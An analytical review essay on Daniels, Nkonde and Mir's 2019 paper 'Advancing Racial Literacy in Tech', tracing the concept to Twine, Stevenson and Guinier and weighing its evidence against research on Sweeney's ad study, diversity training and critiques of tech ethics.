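# "Advancing Racial Literacy in Tech" (Daniels, Nkonde and Mir, 2019)

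## The paper and where the idea of racial literacy came from

*Advancing Racial Literacy in Tech* is a paper of about ten pages by Jessie Daniels, Mutale Nkonde and Darakhshan Mir. The research institute Data & Society published it on 22 May 2019. Daniels, Nkonde and Mir argue that ethics principles, diversity hiring and implicit bias training (courses on the unintended associations people hold about social groups) will not stop technology from harming communities of color. They argue that the people who build technology need racial literacy, which has intellectual, emotional and practical parts.

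Daniels, Nkonde and Mir write mainly for technology companies, but also for anyone who designs or deploys software and for people who teach computer science. The paper is an advocacy document and presents no original data apart from a few remarks from conversations with a scholar and with tech workers. It relies on 26 footnotes, many of which cite newspaper and magazine articles.

"Advancing Racial Literacy in Tech" lists its authors as Daniels, Nkonde and Mir, though later references often put Nkonde first. Daniels, a sociologist at Hunter College and the Graduate Center of the City University of New York, had written about white supremacy before the internet in *White Lies* (1997) and after it in *Cyber Racism* (2009). Nkonde, a policy analyst and former journalist, had advised Congresswoman Yvette Clarke on technology since 2016. She was also on the team that helped introduce the Algorithmic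 Accountability Act in the House of Representatives a month before the paper came out. Mir, a computer scientist at Bucknell University, works on data privacy.

The paper grew out of the fellowship program at Data & Society, an independent nonprofit that studies the social effects of data-driven technology and automation. Daniels and Nkonde were fellows in 2018–19. Mir had been a fellow earlier, in 2016–17 according to the biography in the paper and in 2017–18 according to Data & Society's announcement of the paper.

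Daniels and colleagues call racial literacy a method, a skill and a capacity, but don't give a single definition. Taken together, their descriptions amount to the learned ability to recognize how race and racism work, handle the stress of dealing with them, and act on that understanding. They also don't define "structural racism", which means racial disadvantage that institutions, rules and routine practices produce, whether or not anyone intends it. In *Key Concepts and Definitions for Building Racial Literacy*, a guide for Australian readers, Lentin and Bargallie (2024) use the term "few bad apples" thesis for the opposite view, that racism is just the conduct of ignorant or extreme people.

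Daniels, Nkonde and Mir present racial literacy as a new method. It may have been new to tech companies, but by 2019 the term was about fifteen years old, and scholars in at least three fields were using it to mean rather different things.

### White parents in Leicester

The sociologist France Winddance Twine came to the idea of racial literacy through a dispute about adoption. Opponents of transracial adoption in Britain and the United States had argued, in part, that white parents cannot understand racism and so cannot prepare a Black or mixed-race child for it. Twine (2004), in *A White Side of Black Britain*, answered with a case study of white people raising their birth children. The article draws on seven years of ethnography (long-term fieldwork among the people being studied) and in-depth interviews with 102 members of Black-white interracial families. Twine did the research in Leicester,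 a city in England's East Midlands that had about 293,000 people in 1991, 2.4 percent of them Black by Twine's figure.

Some of these parents were trying to raise children who would think of themselves as Black. Twine identified three things they did, which Grayson (2019) summarizes in *Racial Literacy Is Literacy*, a study of college writing classes. The parents gave their children ideas and words for understanding what race does, brought them into Black social networks, and surrounded them with Black-produced media and symbols of Black struggles. In Leicester, for instance, volunteers taught between twenty and forty pupils at a Saturday school. Six of the twenty who attended all year were of mixed race.

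Twine called this work racial literacy. She argued that it was a kind of antiracist project that sociologists had missed because they were looking at movements and organizations, while this work took place at home.

Most of the white parents did not do it, or not in full. Looking back on the research, Twine (2016), in *Visual Sociology in a Discipline of Words*, put the share who carefully chose Black-produced art, toys, music and other objects for their homes at one-fourth. Having a Black partner and Black children was not enough. Erik Love's review of Twine's later book for Jadaliyya lists five things that set apart the white family members who did become racially literate:

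- the racial and ethnic mix of their friends
- what they picked up informally from those friends and from antiracist politics
- exposure to open white racism
- relationships with Black women
- how conscious of race their Black partner, or the children's Black father, was

An ethnography like this is good evidence of how some parents go about the task, but it covers only one city, Leicester, and cannot measure how well the children fared as a result. Twine and Steinbugler (2006) widened the evidence in a second article, *The Gap Between Whites and Whiteness*, which combined two projects covering 121 interracial families in Britain and the eastern United States, twenty of them gay or lesbian. They described racial literacy as a critical lens that white people can acquire through close relationships, and illustrated it with seven family portraits.

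### The six concepts

Daniels and colleagues credit Twine with six concepts that a racially literate person has to understand. In plain words:

1. Racism is going on now. It did not end with legal segregation or with empire.
2. Race works together with class, gender and sexuality, so a wealthy Black man and a poor Black woman will not meet racism in the same form.
3. People learn racial identities. A child with a white mother and a Black father comes to identify as Black, white or mixed through the way family, school and neighbors treat the child.
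4. People need a vocabulary for race, racism and antiracism. Without one, a parent or a colleague may sense that something is wrong and be unable to explain it.
5. Racial codes need accurate reading. Much of what happens around race happens without any mention of it. Love's example is buying a home, where the location of the house and the terms of the mortgage both carry a history of segregation.
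6. Whiteness has symbolic value. Being white brings status and passes for the normal case. The parents in Leicester saw this in British visual culture, where Black people were either missing or stood for an inferior culture.

Daniels, Nkonde and Mir cite Twine's 2004 article for this list, which looks like a mistake. The list matches, almost item for item, six criteria that Grayson cites from page 92 of Twine's later book, which has the same main title as the article. Twine followed more than forty families over a decade for the book.

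The change in wording matters more than the wrong reference. Several of Twine's criteria are things a person does, such as developing ways of talking about race or being able to decode it. Daniels and colleagues put all six under "intellectual understanding", but a person can agree that racial codes need to be read accurately and still read them badly.

### Stevenson's coping skill

Howard Stevenson, a clinical psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania, developed a version of racial literacy for schools. In *Promoting Racial Literacy in Schools*, Stevenson (2014) treats it as a set of skills to "read, recast, and resolve racially stressful encounters", which are situations involving race that strain a person's ability to cope. Reading an encounter means noticing what is happening, recasting it means reducing the stress to a manageable level, and resolving it means responding without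 overreacting or backing away. Stevenson argues that most schools avoid these encounters because teachers fear looking incompetent or facing an accusation.

The underlying theory is about stress. In *Facing the Moment*, an interview by Juliana Rosati (2016), Stevenson explains that people in real or perceived racial conflicts become tongue-tied and defensive and lose access to what they know. They therefore first need to calm down, ideally within sixty seconds. To do this, they "calculate" their stress by rating it from one to ten, "locate" it in the body, and "communicate" by noticing what they are telling themselves, for example "I can't handle this". They breathe slowly throughout. Students then practice through storytelling, journaling, debating and role-play.

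One student believed that her French teacher was ignoring her because of her race, and had withdrawn so far that she was willing to take an F. Stevenson's team taught her enough French to ask for help in the language, and the teacher responded well. Stevenson does not claim that this corrected the teacher's behavior. He wants teachers to be trained too, and points out that no research shows that believing in social justice keeps people from feeling threatened in a racial encounter. He says they have to practice. The interview includes stories like this one as support, but no measured results.

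For Stevenson, whether an encounter is racially stressful is "in the eye of the person involved". That makes sense for a psychologist, who studies the strain on a particular student or teacher. It also means that the model leaves out harm that nobody notices.

Daniels and colleagues use Stevenson's language in the emotional part of their formula, where they write of resolving racially stressful situations within organizations. But they cite Stevenson's book only once, for a different claim, that researchers working with medical schools have seen real change. The book is an odd source for that claim because it is about schoolchildren and their teachers.

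### Guinier's institutional version

Lani Guinier, a law professor at Harvard, also wrote about racial literacy in 2004 and gave the term a broader meaning. She was marking the fiftieth anniversary of *Brown v. Board of Education*, the 1954 Supreme Court decision against segregated public schools, and she criticized "racial liberalism". Sealey-Ruiz (2013), in *Building Racial Literacy in First-Year Composition*, describes this as a passive approach to equality that casts Black people as victims and does not require white people to act against their own racism. On this reading, *Brown* drew the world's attention but changed little for Black people in practice. Guinier wanted to replace racial liberalism with an approach in which "race functions as a tool of diagnosis, feedback, and assessment".

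The idea of diagnosis is to treat racial inequality as a symptom that an institution is distributing advantage badly, usually in a way that hurts other people as well. Guinier (2009) applied this idea to a real case in a newspaper essay, *Race and Reality in a Front-Porch Encounter*. Police had arrested Henry Louis Gates, a Black Harvard professor, at his home in Cambridge, Massachusetts, after a confrontation with a white sergeant, James Crowley. Commentators were debating which of the two men was the racist. Guinier rejected both stories and turned to wealth, neighborhoods and policing.

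In 2002 the median white household had a net worth of $90,000 and the median Black household $6,000. Guinier took these figures from the economist William Darity, who traces the gap to slavery and to the century after it, when many Black people could not own property. Segregation keeps even middle-class Black families in poor neighborhoods, people come to associate Black men with poverty and crime, and the police give Black men of every income more attention. The encounter on the porch could therefore have gone as it did without anyone there being a bigot. The diagnosis also applies to white people, since 13 percent of white households had no net worth or a negative one, compared with close to a third of Black households.

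Guinier adds that racial literacy should do more than work out how either man could have calmed things down. Stevenson starts from that question. He told Rosati that legal efforts against systemic racism are important but do not help people of color cope with racial trauma or teach people in authority how to behave when they feel threatened. He thinks face-to-face skills are the best place to begin. The two positions are compatible, since a city could train its officers and also rely less on policing. But Guinier and Stevenson disagree about where the main problem lies, and so about what a limited budget should fund first.

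### What the choice of sources changes

Guinier does not appear in any of the paper's 26 footnotes, which is unusual. Grayson found that some education researchers use Guinier's framework alone, while most combine it with Twine's. Lentin and Bargallie credit both Guinier and Twine with first setting out the aim of racial literacy.

The omission matters more because the paper is about changing what technology does to people, not just manners at work. Data & Society announced it as an attempt to think about racism in tech at the level of systems. Twine and Stevenson mostly studied people who deal with racism face to face, such as a mother with her child or a student with a teacher. One of the paper's opening examples is credit scoring that tracks segregated neighborhoods. An engineer who builds such a score will probably never meet the people denied credit because of it, so there may be no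 stressful encounter to read, recast or resolve. Twine's kind of literacy would help somewhat more, because someone who can decode the racial history of a neighborhood might see what the score is measuring. Guinier's version also raises the questions of who gets credit, who profits from the arrangement, and why the company would keep using the score after an engineer objected.

Daniels and colleagues touch on those questions when they ask companies to assess how their products, culture and supply chains contribute to structural racism. But Twine and Stevenson do not give them an explanation of how an institution can keep producing the same result after its staff have learned to see the problem.

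Still, their choice has some merit if the aim is to get a firm started, because a teachable skill is easier to ask for. Stevenson's routine fits into an afternoon workshop, and Twine's criteria would make a decent syllabus. Guinier's diagnosis includes no exercises, and a company that took it seriously might have to change how it makes money.

The danger is that racial literacy then becomes one more course alongside the implicit bias training it was meant to improve on. Lentin and Bargallie reject that use of the term and add that literacy is not enough without active struggle against racist systems. Twine's findings also fit poorly with teaching racial literacy in a workshop. The white parents who became racially literate had learned from friends, partners and political groups, and from seeing racism firsthand, and taking a class was not among the five things that set them apart.

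## The authors' case for racial literacy in technology companies

Daniels, Nkonde and Mir think technology companies need racial literacy because their products can cause racial harm that nobody at the company intends. They open with cases taken mostly from press reports. Face recognition works best on white faces, airport scanners work poorly with Black hairstyles, and in less than a day Twitter users taught Tay, a Microsoft chatbot, to post racist abuse. The only study they describe at any length is by Harvard professor Latanya Sweeney, on the ads that appear when someone searches for a person's name.

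### Sweeney's arrest ads

A colleague searched for Sweeney's name and got an ad headed "Latanya Sweeney, Arrested?", though she had no arrest record. The advertiser, Instant Checkmate, sells public records about individuals. When Sweeney searched for three women named Jill, its ads did not include the word "arrest", though the company's database held arrest records under all three names.

Sweeney (2013), in *Discrimination in Online Ad Delivery*, tested whether this was a pattern. She took 63 first names, nearly all from earlier research on names parents give mostly to Black or mostly to white babies, and collected 2,184 full names of real people who had them. In online photographs, 88 percent of the pictures for the Black-associated names showed Black people and 96 percent of those for the white-associated names showed white people, which suggested that the first names were a good guide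 to race. In September and October 2012, she searched for each full name once on Google and once on the Reuters news site, where Google also supplied the ads.

Daniels and colleagues report that ads for Black-associated names suggested an arrest record 81–86 percent of the time on Reuters and 92–95 percent on Google, and that "the same was not true" of white-associated names. The percentages come from Sweeney's abstract but cover only the three first names with the highest rates on Reuters. In Sweeney's table, they are also shares of the ads from only one advertiser, Instant Checkmate.

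| First names | Reuters | Google |
|---|---|---|
| DeShawn, Darnell, Jermaine | 81–86% | 92–95% |
| Geoffrey, Jill, Emma | 23–29% | 0–60% |
| All Black-associated names | 60% (291 of 488) | 92% (335 of 366) |
| All white-associated names | 48% (308 of 638) | 80% (53 of 66) |

The zero is for Emma, a name for which Google showed no Instant Checkmate ads. Across all the names, the difference between Black-associated and white-associated names was twelve percentage points on each site. That is much smaller than the paper implies, and on Google most of the ads for white-associated names also suggested an arrest. Some names went against the pattern, such as Dustin, a white-associated name that drew arrest ads 81 percent of the time on Reuters, and Imani, a Black-associated name that drew them only 25 percent of the time.

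Still, the overall difference was statistically significant on both sites, so chance is a poor explanation for it. Sweeney also applied a rule of thumb from American employment law, under which a practice may count as discriminatory, regardless of intent, if one group's rate of good outcomes is less than 80 percent of another's. She treated a neutral ad as the good outcome and found that the rate for Black-associated names was 77 percent of the rate for white-associated names on Reuters and 40 percent on Google. Her counts also show a larger gap that Daniels and colleagues don't mention. Google showed 366 Instant Checkmate ads for 835 Black-associated full names, but only 66 for 1,349 white-associated ones. Sweeney doesn't test or explain that difference.

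Daniels and colleagues conclude that there was "simply, a racial bias in the algorithm", but Sweeney left the cause open. Instant Checkmate told her that it had given Google the same ad texts for groups of last names, regardless of first name. An advertiser could supply several texts for one search, and Google's system would give them equal weight at first, then favor the ones that drew more clicks. If people clicked on "Arrested?" more often when the name sounded Black, the system would show it more often for those names. Sweeney couldn't tell whether this had happened or whether the company had supplied different texts after all.

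The click explanation would fit Daniels, Nkonde and Mir's argument. They write that the ad system worked as its designers intended, but that the designers had not considered how race works in society. A system that learns from clicks could pick up the public's prejudices without anyone writing code about race.

### "Math can't discriminate"

According to Daniels and colleagues, the chief barrier to racial literacy is the belief that race doesn't matter to technology. Their evidence is a remark by Safiya Noble, who wrote *Algorithms of Oppression* (2018), a book about racism in search engines. She told them that people in tech often argue that code is just math and "math can't discriminate".

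The belief is partly right, because a formula has no attitudes and always gives the same output for the same inputs. But applying the same formula to everyone doesn't guarantee equal results, as an invented example shows.

Suppose a lender receives 1,000 applications from each of two postal areas. Black people make up 80 percent of the applicants in the first area and 10 percent in the second. The lender's software has no record of applicants' race. It approves 50 percent of applicants in the first area and 80 percent in the second, and within each area it approves Black applicants at the same rate as everyone else.

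- Black applicants: 400 of 800 get a loan in the first area and 80 of 100 in the second. That makes 480 of 900, or 53 percent.
- Other applicants: 100 of 200 get a loan in the first area and 720 of 900 in the second. That makes 820 of 1,100, or 75 percent.

The postal area is a proxy, a variable that carries information about race even when race isn't in the data. The lender can't fix the problem by deleting race from its records, because race was never in them. It also can't detect the problem, because calculating the 53 and 75 percent rates requires knowing which applicants are Black. The ratio between the two rates is about 72 percent, which would fall short of the 80 percent rule if these were job applications.

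If people in the first area do repay less often, the lender will say that the software measures risk, and a critic will answer that segregation helped create that risk. The arithmetic doesn't show whether the lender is acting unfairly, but it does show that a company hasn't dealt with race just because it stops collecting data on it.

That idea is a form of color-blindness, the view that ignoring race is the best way to be fair. An April 2019 Quartz essay, *"Color-blindness" is a bad approach to solving bias in algorithms*, makes the same case as the paper, often in the same words. It adds the example of SketchFactor, an app that let people report "sketchy" parts of town so that others could avoid them. If users were more afraid of Black neighborhoods, their reports would mark those neighborhoods as dangerous even if the app never asked about race.

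The essay also recommends that product teams ask three questions about how racial bias might influence the technology, which existing racial structures might affect its design, and how the team's own racial makeup shapes its ideas about the technology's use. A team that asked the second question about SketchFactor would probably have anticipated the trouble. This is easy to say in hindsight, though, and the essay gives no example of a team that changed a product after asking these questions.

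### What companies were already doing

Companies had already made some efforts to address race by 2019, so the authors need to explain why those efforts fall short. In a June 2019 talk, which Data & Society released as *Why Now is the Time for Racial Literacy in Tech*, Daniels called three of them "cul de sacs": the pipeline explanation, implicit bias, and talk of ethics and fairness that leaves race out. The paper's list is slightly different and includes diversity and inclusion.

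The pipeline explanation is the claim that tech workforces lack Black and Latino staff because too few qualified candidates apply. Daniels answered that qualified people are available now, that companies don't hire them in fair numbers, and that those they do hire often have a miserable time. The paper offers Facebook's workforce, 4 percent Latino and 2 percent Black, as typical, but such figures don't distinguish a shortage of candidates from a refusal to hire them. Quartz published a more useful comparison, in which 6 percent of people with at least a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics were Black and 8 percent were Hispanic, while the averages among technical workers at Google, Microsoft, Facebook and Twitter were 1 percent and 3 percent.

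Those figures are evidence against a simple shortage, but they include biologists and civil engineers who may never apply for a software job, so they don't prove that hiring accounts for the whole gap. The authors also partly accept the pipeline explanation. They write that minority students keep failing to enter tech careers or stay in them, and they put part of the blame on how computer science is taught.

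Daniels and colleagues' criticism of diversity and inclusion programs, which companies use to recruit, keep and promote people from under-represented groups, is more about language. They favor diverse teams and cite research that links such teams to better financial results. But tech workers told them that people often talk about "diversity and inclusion" to avoid talking about race. Coworkers say "background" or "experience" instead, and the few Black and Latino employees end up having to educate everyone else. A program could also meet its goal of hiring more people without changing the invented lender's software.

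The authors criticize implicit bias training most harshly. Such training often uses the Implicit Association Test (IAT), a computer test that infers the strength of people's associations about social groups from how fast they sort words and pictures. The authors object that twenty years of work on implicit bias have "not paid off", and that the idea of a "hard-wired" bias leaves people thinking they can't change.

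The paper supports the first objection with a magazine article criticizing the IAT as a measuring tool. Whether training changes what people do is a separate question, which later research has tested more directly. The second objection conflicts with one of the paper's own sources. To show that people can unlearn deep biases, Daniels, Nkonde and Mir cite a 2001 psychology article on the "malleability of implicit prejudice". At least some researchers on implicit bias had therefore never thought it was fixed, and the authors use their work to promote the alternative. The authors also say that IATs "consistently demonstrate" widespread bias, shortly before citing the article that disputes the test's value.

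Race-neutral talk about ethics is the newest of the authors' targets. They call the turn to ethics in tech promising but "incomplete without a racial lens", and in her talk Daniels said that discussions of fairness had hidden race "through abstraction". A company can promise to avoid bias without asking which groups its product might hurt, or why. *Algorithmic Fairness and Color-blind Racism* (2024) later gave this complaint some support, describing research on algorithmic fairness as mostly disconnected from scholarship on racism, even though cases of racial bias are the main reason the research exists.

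The Quartz essay gives a weaker example, Stanford's institute for human-centered AI, where more than 100 of the first 121 faculty members "appear to be white". Judging race by appearance is imprecise, and the count doesn't describe the institute's research.

The objections form a more coherent case than the evidence for each might lead a reader to expect. In the lending example, a team that was more diverse, had taken a bias test or had signed a list of principles would help only if someone on it recognized what the postal area stood for, was willing to raise it, and could get the software changed. This shared requirement is the best argument for a method that combines knowledge, willingness to speak up, and action.

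### The three components

The intellectual component is an understanding of how structural racism works in algorithms, social media platforms and "technologies not yet developed". The authors draw its content from Twine's six concepts, none of which is about technology. Daniels came closer to discussing technology in her talk, where she described interviewing young people for *Cyber Racism* about websites that disguise racist propaganda. Some who were skilled at using the internet still concluded that slavery might not have been so bad. Those who recognized the propaganda also knew something about slavery. This illustrates well why technical skill isn't enough, though the interviewees were reading websites rather than building them.

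Daniels used her own experience to explain the need for the emotional component, which borrows from Stevenson. About twenty-five years earlier, she had assumed that people who complained of racism were too sensitive. Then she got a job transcribing more than 250 interviews with middle-class Black Americans, and hearing so many similar accounts changed her mind. She still found it painful to admit her earlier view in public. She suggested that people who think of themselves as smart are especially ashamed of not having known, and that shame keeps them quiet. She also said she did not know how to give large numbers of people a similar experience.

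The authors present this component as five stages, which they adapted from *The White Journey to Racial Awareness*, a post by Mehta (2017) on an Education Week blog.

| Mehta's stage | The version in the paper |
|---|---|
| Ignorant: sees no problem and gives offense without knowing it | Denial: sees no problem |
| Absent: stays out of discussions for fear of saying the wrong thing | Absence: would rather stay out of discussions |
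| Confessional: talks at length about personal growth and wants approval from people of color | Confessional: is starting to understand racism and has to tell everyone |
| Comfortable: sees personal and institutional racism, and can raise it and move people toward action | Comfortable: can recognize structural racism |
| Transformational: also has the credibility to ask hard questions and open up new possibilities | Transformational: is committed to work on stopping the harm |

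Mehta called the scheme a personal observation and "not a piece of scientific research". It described white people and paired each stage with the reaction it tends to get from people of color, such as weariness at the confessional stage. Daniels and colleagues drop those reactions and apply the stages to "those confronted with racial bias". Read literally, that phrase would include a Black engineer, who is unlikely to start out denying that racism exists.

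Changing "ignorant" to "denial" also matters, because someone who doesn't know about a problem may need only information, which someone in denial will resist. The stages have little to do with emotional skill. The fourth is mostly knowledge and the fifth is a commitment to act, so those two overlap with the other two components. The list of stages also leaves out how anyone moves from one to the next. Mehta had no general answer, but credited years of teaching students of color.

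Action is the least detailed of the three. The authors write that change can start with employees or at the top, and that an organization can use "proven management strategies" once it has made a commitment. They cite a web page on the eight-step model of John Kotter, a writer on business leadership. According to Utah State University's summary, *John Kotter's 8-Step Change Model*, leaders create urgency, form a coalition, develop a vision, communicate it, remove obstacles, recognize early wins, build on them, and anchor the change in the organization's culture.

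Calling Kotter's model "proven" is too strong. Appelbaum, Habashy and colleagues (2012), in *Back to the future*, carried out what they call the first formal review of the model, fifteen years after Kotter introduced it. They found no evidence against it and recommended it as a planning tool, alongside others. The model would also work equally well for a company that wanted to launch the biased lending software. It can't help the lender decide whether to drop the postal area, change the approval threshold or withdraw the product, and neither can anything else in "Advancing Racial Literacy in Tech".

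Nkonde was more specific in a lecture at the University of Notre Dame in September 2020, which Beasley published as *A New Framework for Advancing Racial Literacy in Tech*. She applied the three components to disinformation aimed at Black voters. The intellectual part was knowing that Russian propaganda had exploited American racism for most of a century, so its return in 2016 should not have surprised anyone. The emotional part was the discomfort that makes editors and companies avoid the subject. For action, she said she would advise TikTok, whose content advisory board she had joined, to ban accounts that spread conspiracy theories, even if it lost advertising revenue. A company could at least do this, but it might adopt the same ban without any racial literacy, because it didn't want to host falsehoods.

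Daniels claimed only that racial literacy could help people do less harm with technology. She said it would be naive to expect racial literacy to dismantle structures of inequality.

### The interviews

Daniels and colleagues give almost no details of the conversations behind the paper. They refer once to what "people in tech have told us" and quote Noble twice, but do not describe a sample, list of questions or method. In November 2019, VentureBeat reported in *AI ethics is all about power* that the team had interviewed employees of mid-sized and large tech companies and found that race was a taboo subject at many of them. Nkonde told the reporter that people "want to pretend that it doesn't matter".

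In her Notre Dame lecture, Nkonde said the team had held "ethnographic interviews" with thirty people, half of them vice presidents of engineering at major tech firms and half diversity and inclusion staff. The engineers "didn't see race", thought it had no place in technical design, and did not consider how postal codes and similar data carry racial meaning. The diversity staff knew the history and saw the dangers. According to Nkonde, the two groups had no shared language and no process for talking to each other.

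Thirty interviews are enough to show that some senior people hold these attitudes, and to suggest how a problem gets missed. A vice president who has never thought about postal codes could easily approve the invented lender's software. The interviews can't show how common the attitude is. Nkonde did not say how many companies took part, how the team found its interviewees, or how many of the fifteen or so engineers held the view she described. Some of the contrast with diversity staff was also to be expected, because companies hire them to know about race.

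Inferring a cause from the interviews is even harder. Nkonde said the lack of a shared language had led Facebook to deny responsibility for what people posted in 2016. But she also pointed out that platforms earn advertising revenue from posts that get a strong response, which would be reason enough for a company to leave them up. Diversity staff may also have no power to hold back a product, in which case it could still be released even if the two groups understood each other perfectly. To find out which explanation is right, a researcher would need to follow product decisions as teams make them and see what happens after someone brings up race.

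## Competing views and the evidence between them

Research on diversity and implicit bias training comes closest to testing the paper's method. Those researchers were not replying to Daniels, Nkonde and Mir, and Timnit Gebru, Ruha Benjamin and Ben Green, three critics of the tech industry whose arguments bear on the paper, were not either. Daniels answered one of the main objections in her 2019 talk.

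### Training and conduct

Supporters of training can cite a large literature that finds positive effects on average. In *A meta-analytical integration of over 40 years of research on diversity training*, Bezrukova, Spell and colleagues (2016) combined 260 samples and found an average effect of 0.38 standard deviations, which means that the average trained person scored higher than about 65 percent of untrained people. But the effects were largest on what people learned and how they felt about the course, and smaller on attitudes and behavior.

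In *The impact of diversity training on workplace behavior*, Zirn and Wißhak (2025) looked only at conduct on the job at least a week after training. They found twelve usable studies among 4,853 articles. Nine relied entirely on trainees' reports of their own behavior. Two used only other evidence, such as coworkers' ratings, and on average those two found no benefit. Two studies are too few to prove that training does nothing, but people who have taken a course on bias have an obvious reason to report their own behavior favorably.

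*Prejudice Reduction* (Paluck, Porat and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 418 randomized experiments from 2007 to 2019. The small experiments reported much larger effects than the large ones, which suggests that small studies with disappointing results went unpublished.

| What the reviewers combined | Average effect | Effect in the stricter subset |
|---|---|---|
| Paluck and colleagues: all 418 experiments | 0.36 | 0.19 (largest fifth) |
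| Their 107 studies of cognitive and emotional training | 0.35 | 0.22 (25 largest) |
| Their 20 studies of antibias, multicultural and moral education | 0.30 | 0.23 (5 largest) |
| Their 6 studies of diversity training | 0.30 | 0.07 (2 largest) |
| Zirn and Wißhak: 12 studies of conduct at work | 0.29 | −0.04 (2 without self-reports) |

Only one of the six diversity training experiments tested a course as a large employer would run it. Chang, Milkman and colleagues (2019), in *The mixed effects of online diversity training*, invited 10,983 employees of a global organization to an hour-long online course, and 3,016 started it. The researchers randomly assigned some of them to a course on stereotyping, which included an Implicit Association Test (IAT) with feedback, and the rest to a similar-looking course on active listening. Over the next few months, the organization made requests of employees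 that were not linked to the course, asking them to pick colleagues to mentor over coffee, nominate colleagues for excellence, and take a phone call with a new hire.

Employees who took the stereotyping course were more willing to admit that they were as racially biased as other people. None of the three measures of behavior toward women changed overall. In the United States, these employees nominated slightly more colleagues from racial minorities, but the increase came from employees who were themselves from minorities, and the change among white employees was about zero.

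Arslan, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Behaviorally Designed Training Leads to More Diverse Hiring*, got better results with a seven-minute video. They emailed it to managers at a large telecommunications and engineering company just before the managers chose whom to interview. In it, two senior executives asked managers to think about which perspectives their team lacked. The trial covered 10,433 job openings in the second half of 2022. Managers became 2.1 percentage points, or 20 percent, more likely to hire a non-national (a citizen of a country other than the one where the job was). More women reached the shortlist, but the rise in women hired was small enough to be chance.

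The researchers hadn't planned the nationality analysis, which makes it weaker evidence. They had wanted to study race, but the company could supply only nationality data. They also point out that managers may simply have complied with a request from a senior leader. That would still be useful, because a company can arrange for a senior leader to make such a request.

*Examining the effectiveness of interventions to reduce discriminatory behavior at work* (2024) combined 208 effects from 70 articles. Short-term education and reminders about bias did little to change behavior. The most helpful methods acted on behavior directly, for example by making people accountable for their decisions or changing social norms. Forscher, Lai and colleagues (2019) found that researchers can shift people's scores on implicit measures, but that these shifts don't explain changes in behavior, which were generally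 trivial. Daniels, Nkonde and Mir were therefore largely right about implicit bias training, and these studies are stronger evidence for their view than the magazine article they cited.

Those results also count against racial literacy if it is taught as a course, and research on antiracism training, the closest kind of training to it, is thin. *A systematic review of diversity, equity, and inclusion and antiracism training studies* found only eight studies of antiracism training, three-quarters of them on a single session. Of those eight and the fifteen studies of diversity, equity and inclusion training it also reviewed, 13 percent used a randomized design.

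Some evidence indirectly supports parts of the method. Zirn and Wißhak found an average effect of 0.44 when trainees set goals or planned specific actions, against 0.10 when they didn't, which favors including a commitment to act. The emotional training in Paluck and colleagues' review includes methods for controlling one's feelings, as Stevenson's does. But those experiments measured prejudice, while Stevenson wants people to cope better with a tense encounter, and a person could improve in one of these ways without improving in the other.

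A fair trial would randomly assign product teams to racial literacy training, implicit bias training or an unrelated course. Months later, each team would review software with a hidden racial proxy. The researchers would record whether anyone found the proxy, raised it and got it changed, rather than only asking the teams how much they had learned.

### The claim about medicine

Daniels and colleagues claim one success for their method, writing that racial literacy "has already proven effective in the field of medicine" and that medical schools have become better at training physicians and nurses to do less harm. Their footnotes for this passage cite Stevenson's book about schools, an article on the socialization of doctoral students, and a 2010 article by Carole Schroeder and Robin DiAngelo on a project at the University of Washington School of Nursing.

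Only the nursing article is about health care, and its title describes a project on the school's "sociopolitical climate". A better climate for nursing students would be good, but it isn't the same as better treatment of patients, and a nursing school doesn't train physicians. Daniels and colleagues would need a comparison of how clinicians with and without the training treat patients of different races, and they don't give one.

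Later work on implicit bias training in health care doesn't fill the gap. *The nature and validity of implicit bias training for health care providers* (Hagiwara, Duffy and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 77 studies published from 2003 to 2022. About half of the training focused mainly on race or ethnicity. In about two-thirds of cases, it wasn't clear whether the training addressed prejudice (feelings about a group) or stereotypes (beliefs about it), which makes it hard even to choose the right outcome to measure.

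*Self-reported impacts one year after a brief health equity/implicit bias course* seems more encouraging. Three-quarters of the clinicians who answered a follow-up survey said the course had affected their teaching, mentoring or practice. But only 56 of 119 answered, those who liked the course may have been more likely to reply, and the survey relied on clinicians' own accounts. Racial literacy may work in medicine, but it is wrong to call it "proven" there.

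### Ignorance or incentives

Even if training taught every engineer to recognize a racial proxy, a company might still release a product that uses one. Gebru, a computer scientist who co-led a Google team on AI ethics until the company fired her in December 2020, argues that institutions have to change first. Stanford HAI's *Timnit Gebru* (2022) reports her example, a Moroccan colleague she hired shortly before she left. He told people at Google how the Moroccan government used social media to harass citizens and journalists, and that his friends had been imprisoned, but nothing changed. Gebru explained that a company can simply say, "Sorry, I don't care about Morocco."

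The example is a serious problem for the paper. The colleague understood the harm, was willing to talk about it and tried to get others to act, so he had roughly what the three components of racial literacy are meant to supply, but he lacked power. Gebru has since founded a research institute that pays people from affected communities to study these systems, and she wants the option of refusing a harmful technology altogether.

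In a related criticism, Green (2021) argues in the special issue *Technology Ethics in Action* that tech ethics in general is "vague and toothless", focuses on individual engineers and design choices, and ends up serving corporate incentives. Companies can then use the language of ethics to deflect criticism and resist regulation. Racial literacy is less vague than a promise to be fair, but a company could use a workshop on it in the same way.

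In a May 2026 speech reported in *The Fight for Civil Rights in the Age of AI* (Hendrix, 2026), Benjamin, a professor of African American studies at Princeton, blamed the problem on "a fundamentally corrupt ideology of power and governance" rather than a handful of discriminatory technologies. Her best evidence that outside pressure works concerns data centers, not software. She said she had read that communities had stopped or delayed two out of every three data centers they challenged, and that Microsoft had listed community opposition as a liability. But Benjamin also calls herself a cultural worker and thinks people's values give rise to their demands for policy. In her view, teaching people about race matters mainly because it helps them put pressure on companies from outside.

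Daniels had conceded much of this in the 2019 talk that Data & Society released, calling it "naïve" to expect racial literacy to dismantle structures of inequality. Her reply to people who find the problem too big was that it was too important not to try, and that racial literacy could still reduce harm. This claim is more modest and much easier to defend than the paper's, which is about imagining "a different world" and breaking free from old patterns.

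The reply is stronger for some products than for others. It's hard to see who profits from an airport scanner that can't handle Black hairstyles. If the designers didn't think of those hairstyles, teaching them to do so could be enough. The ads that suggested an arrest record are different, because an advertising company earns money from clicks. If "Arrested?" drew more clicks, an engineer who wanted to remove it would be asking the company to give up revenue. Racial literacy might help the engineer explain why it should, but the company would still lose that revenue.

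Daniels also gave an answer based on incentives, saying that research had shown how to make workplaces fairer by appealing to people's wish to look good to others. The findings on accountability and social norms are consistent with that. But if people behave better because others are watching, a company might get the same result without a course on racism, by requiring them to justify their decisions. Bezrukova, who led the 2016 review of diversity training, said that "the whole system needs to be addressed" for training to be truly effective (University at Buffalo, 2024).

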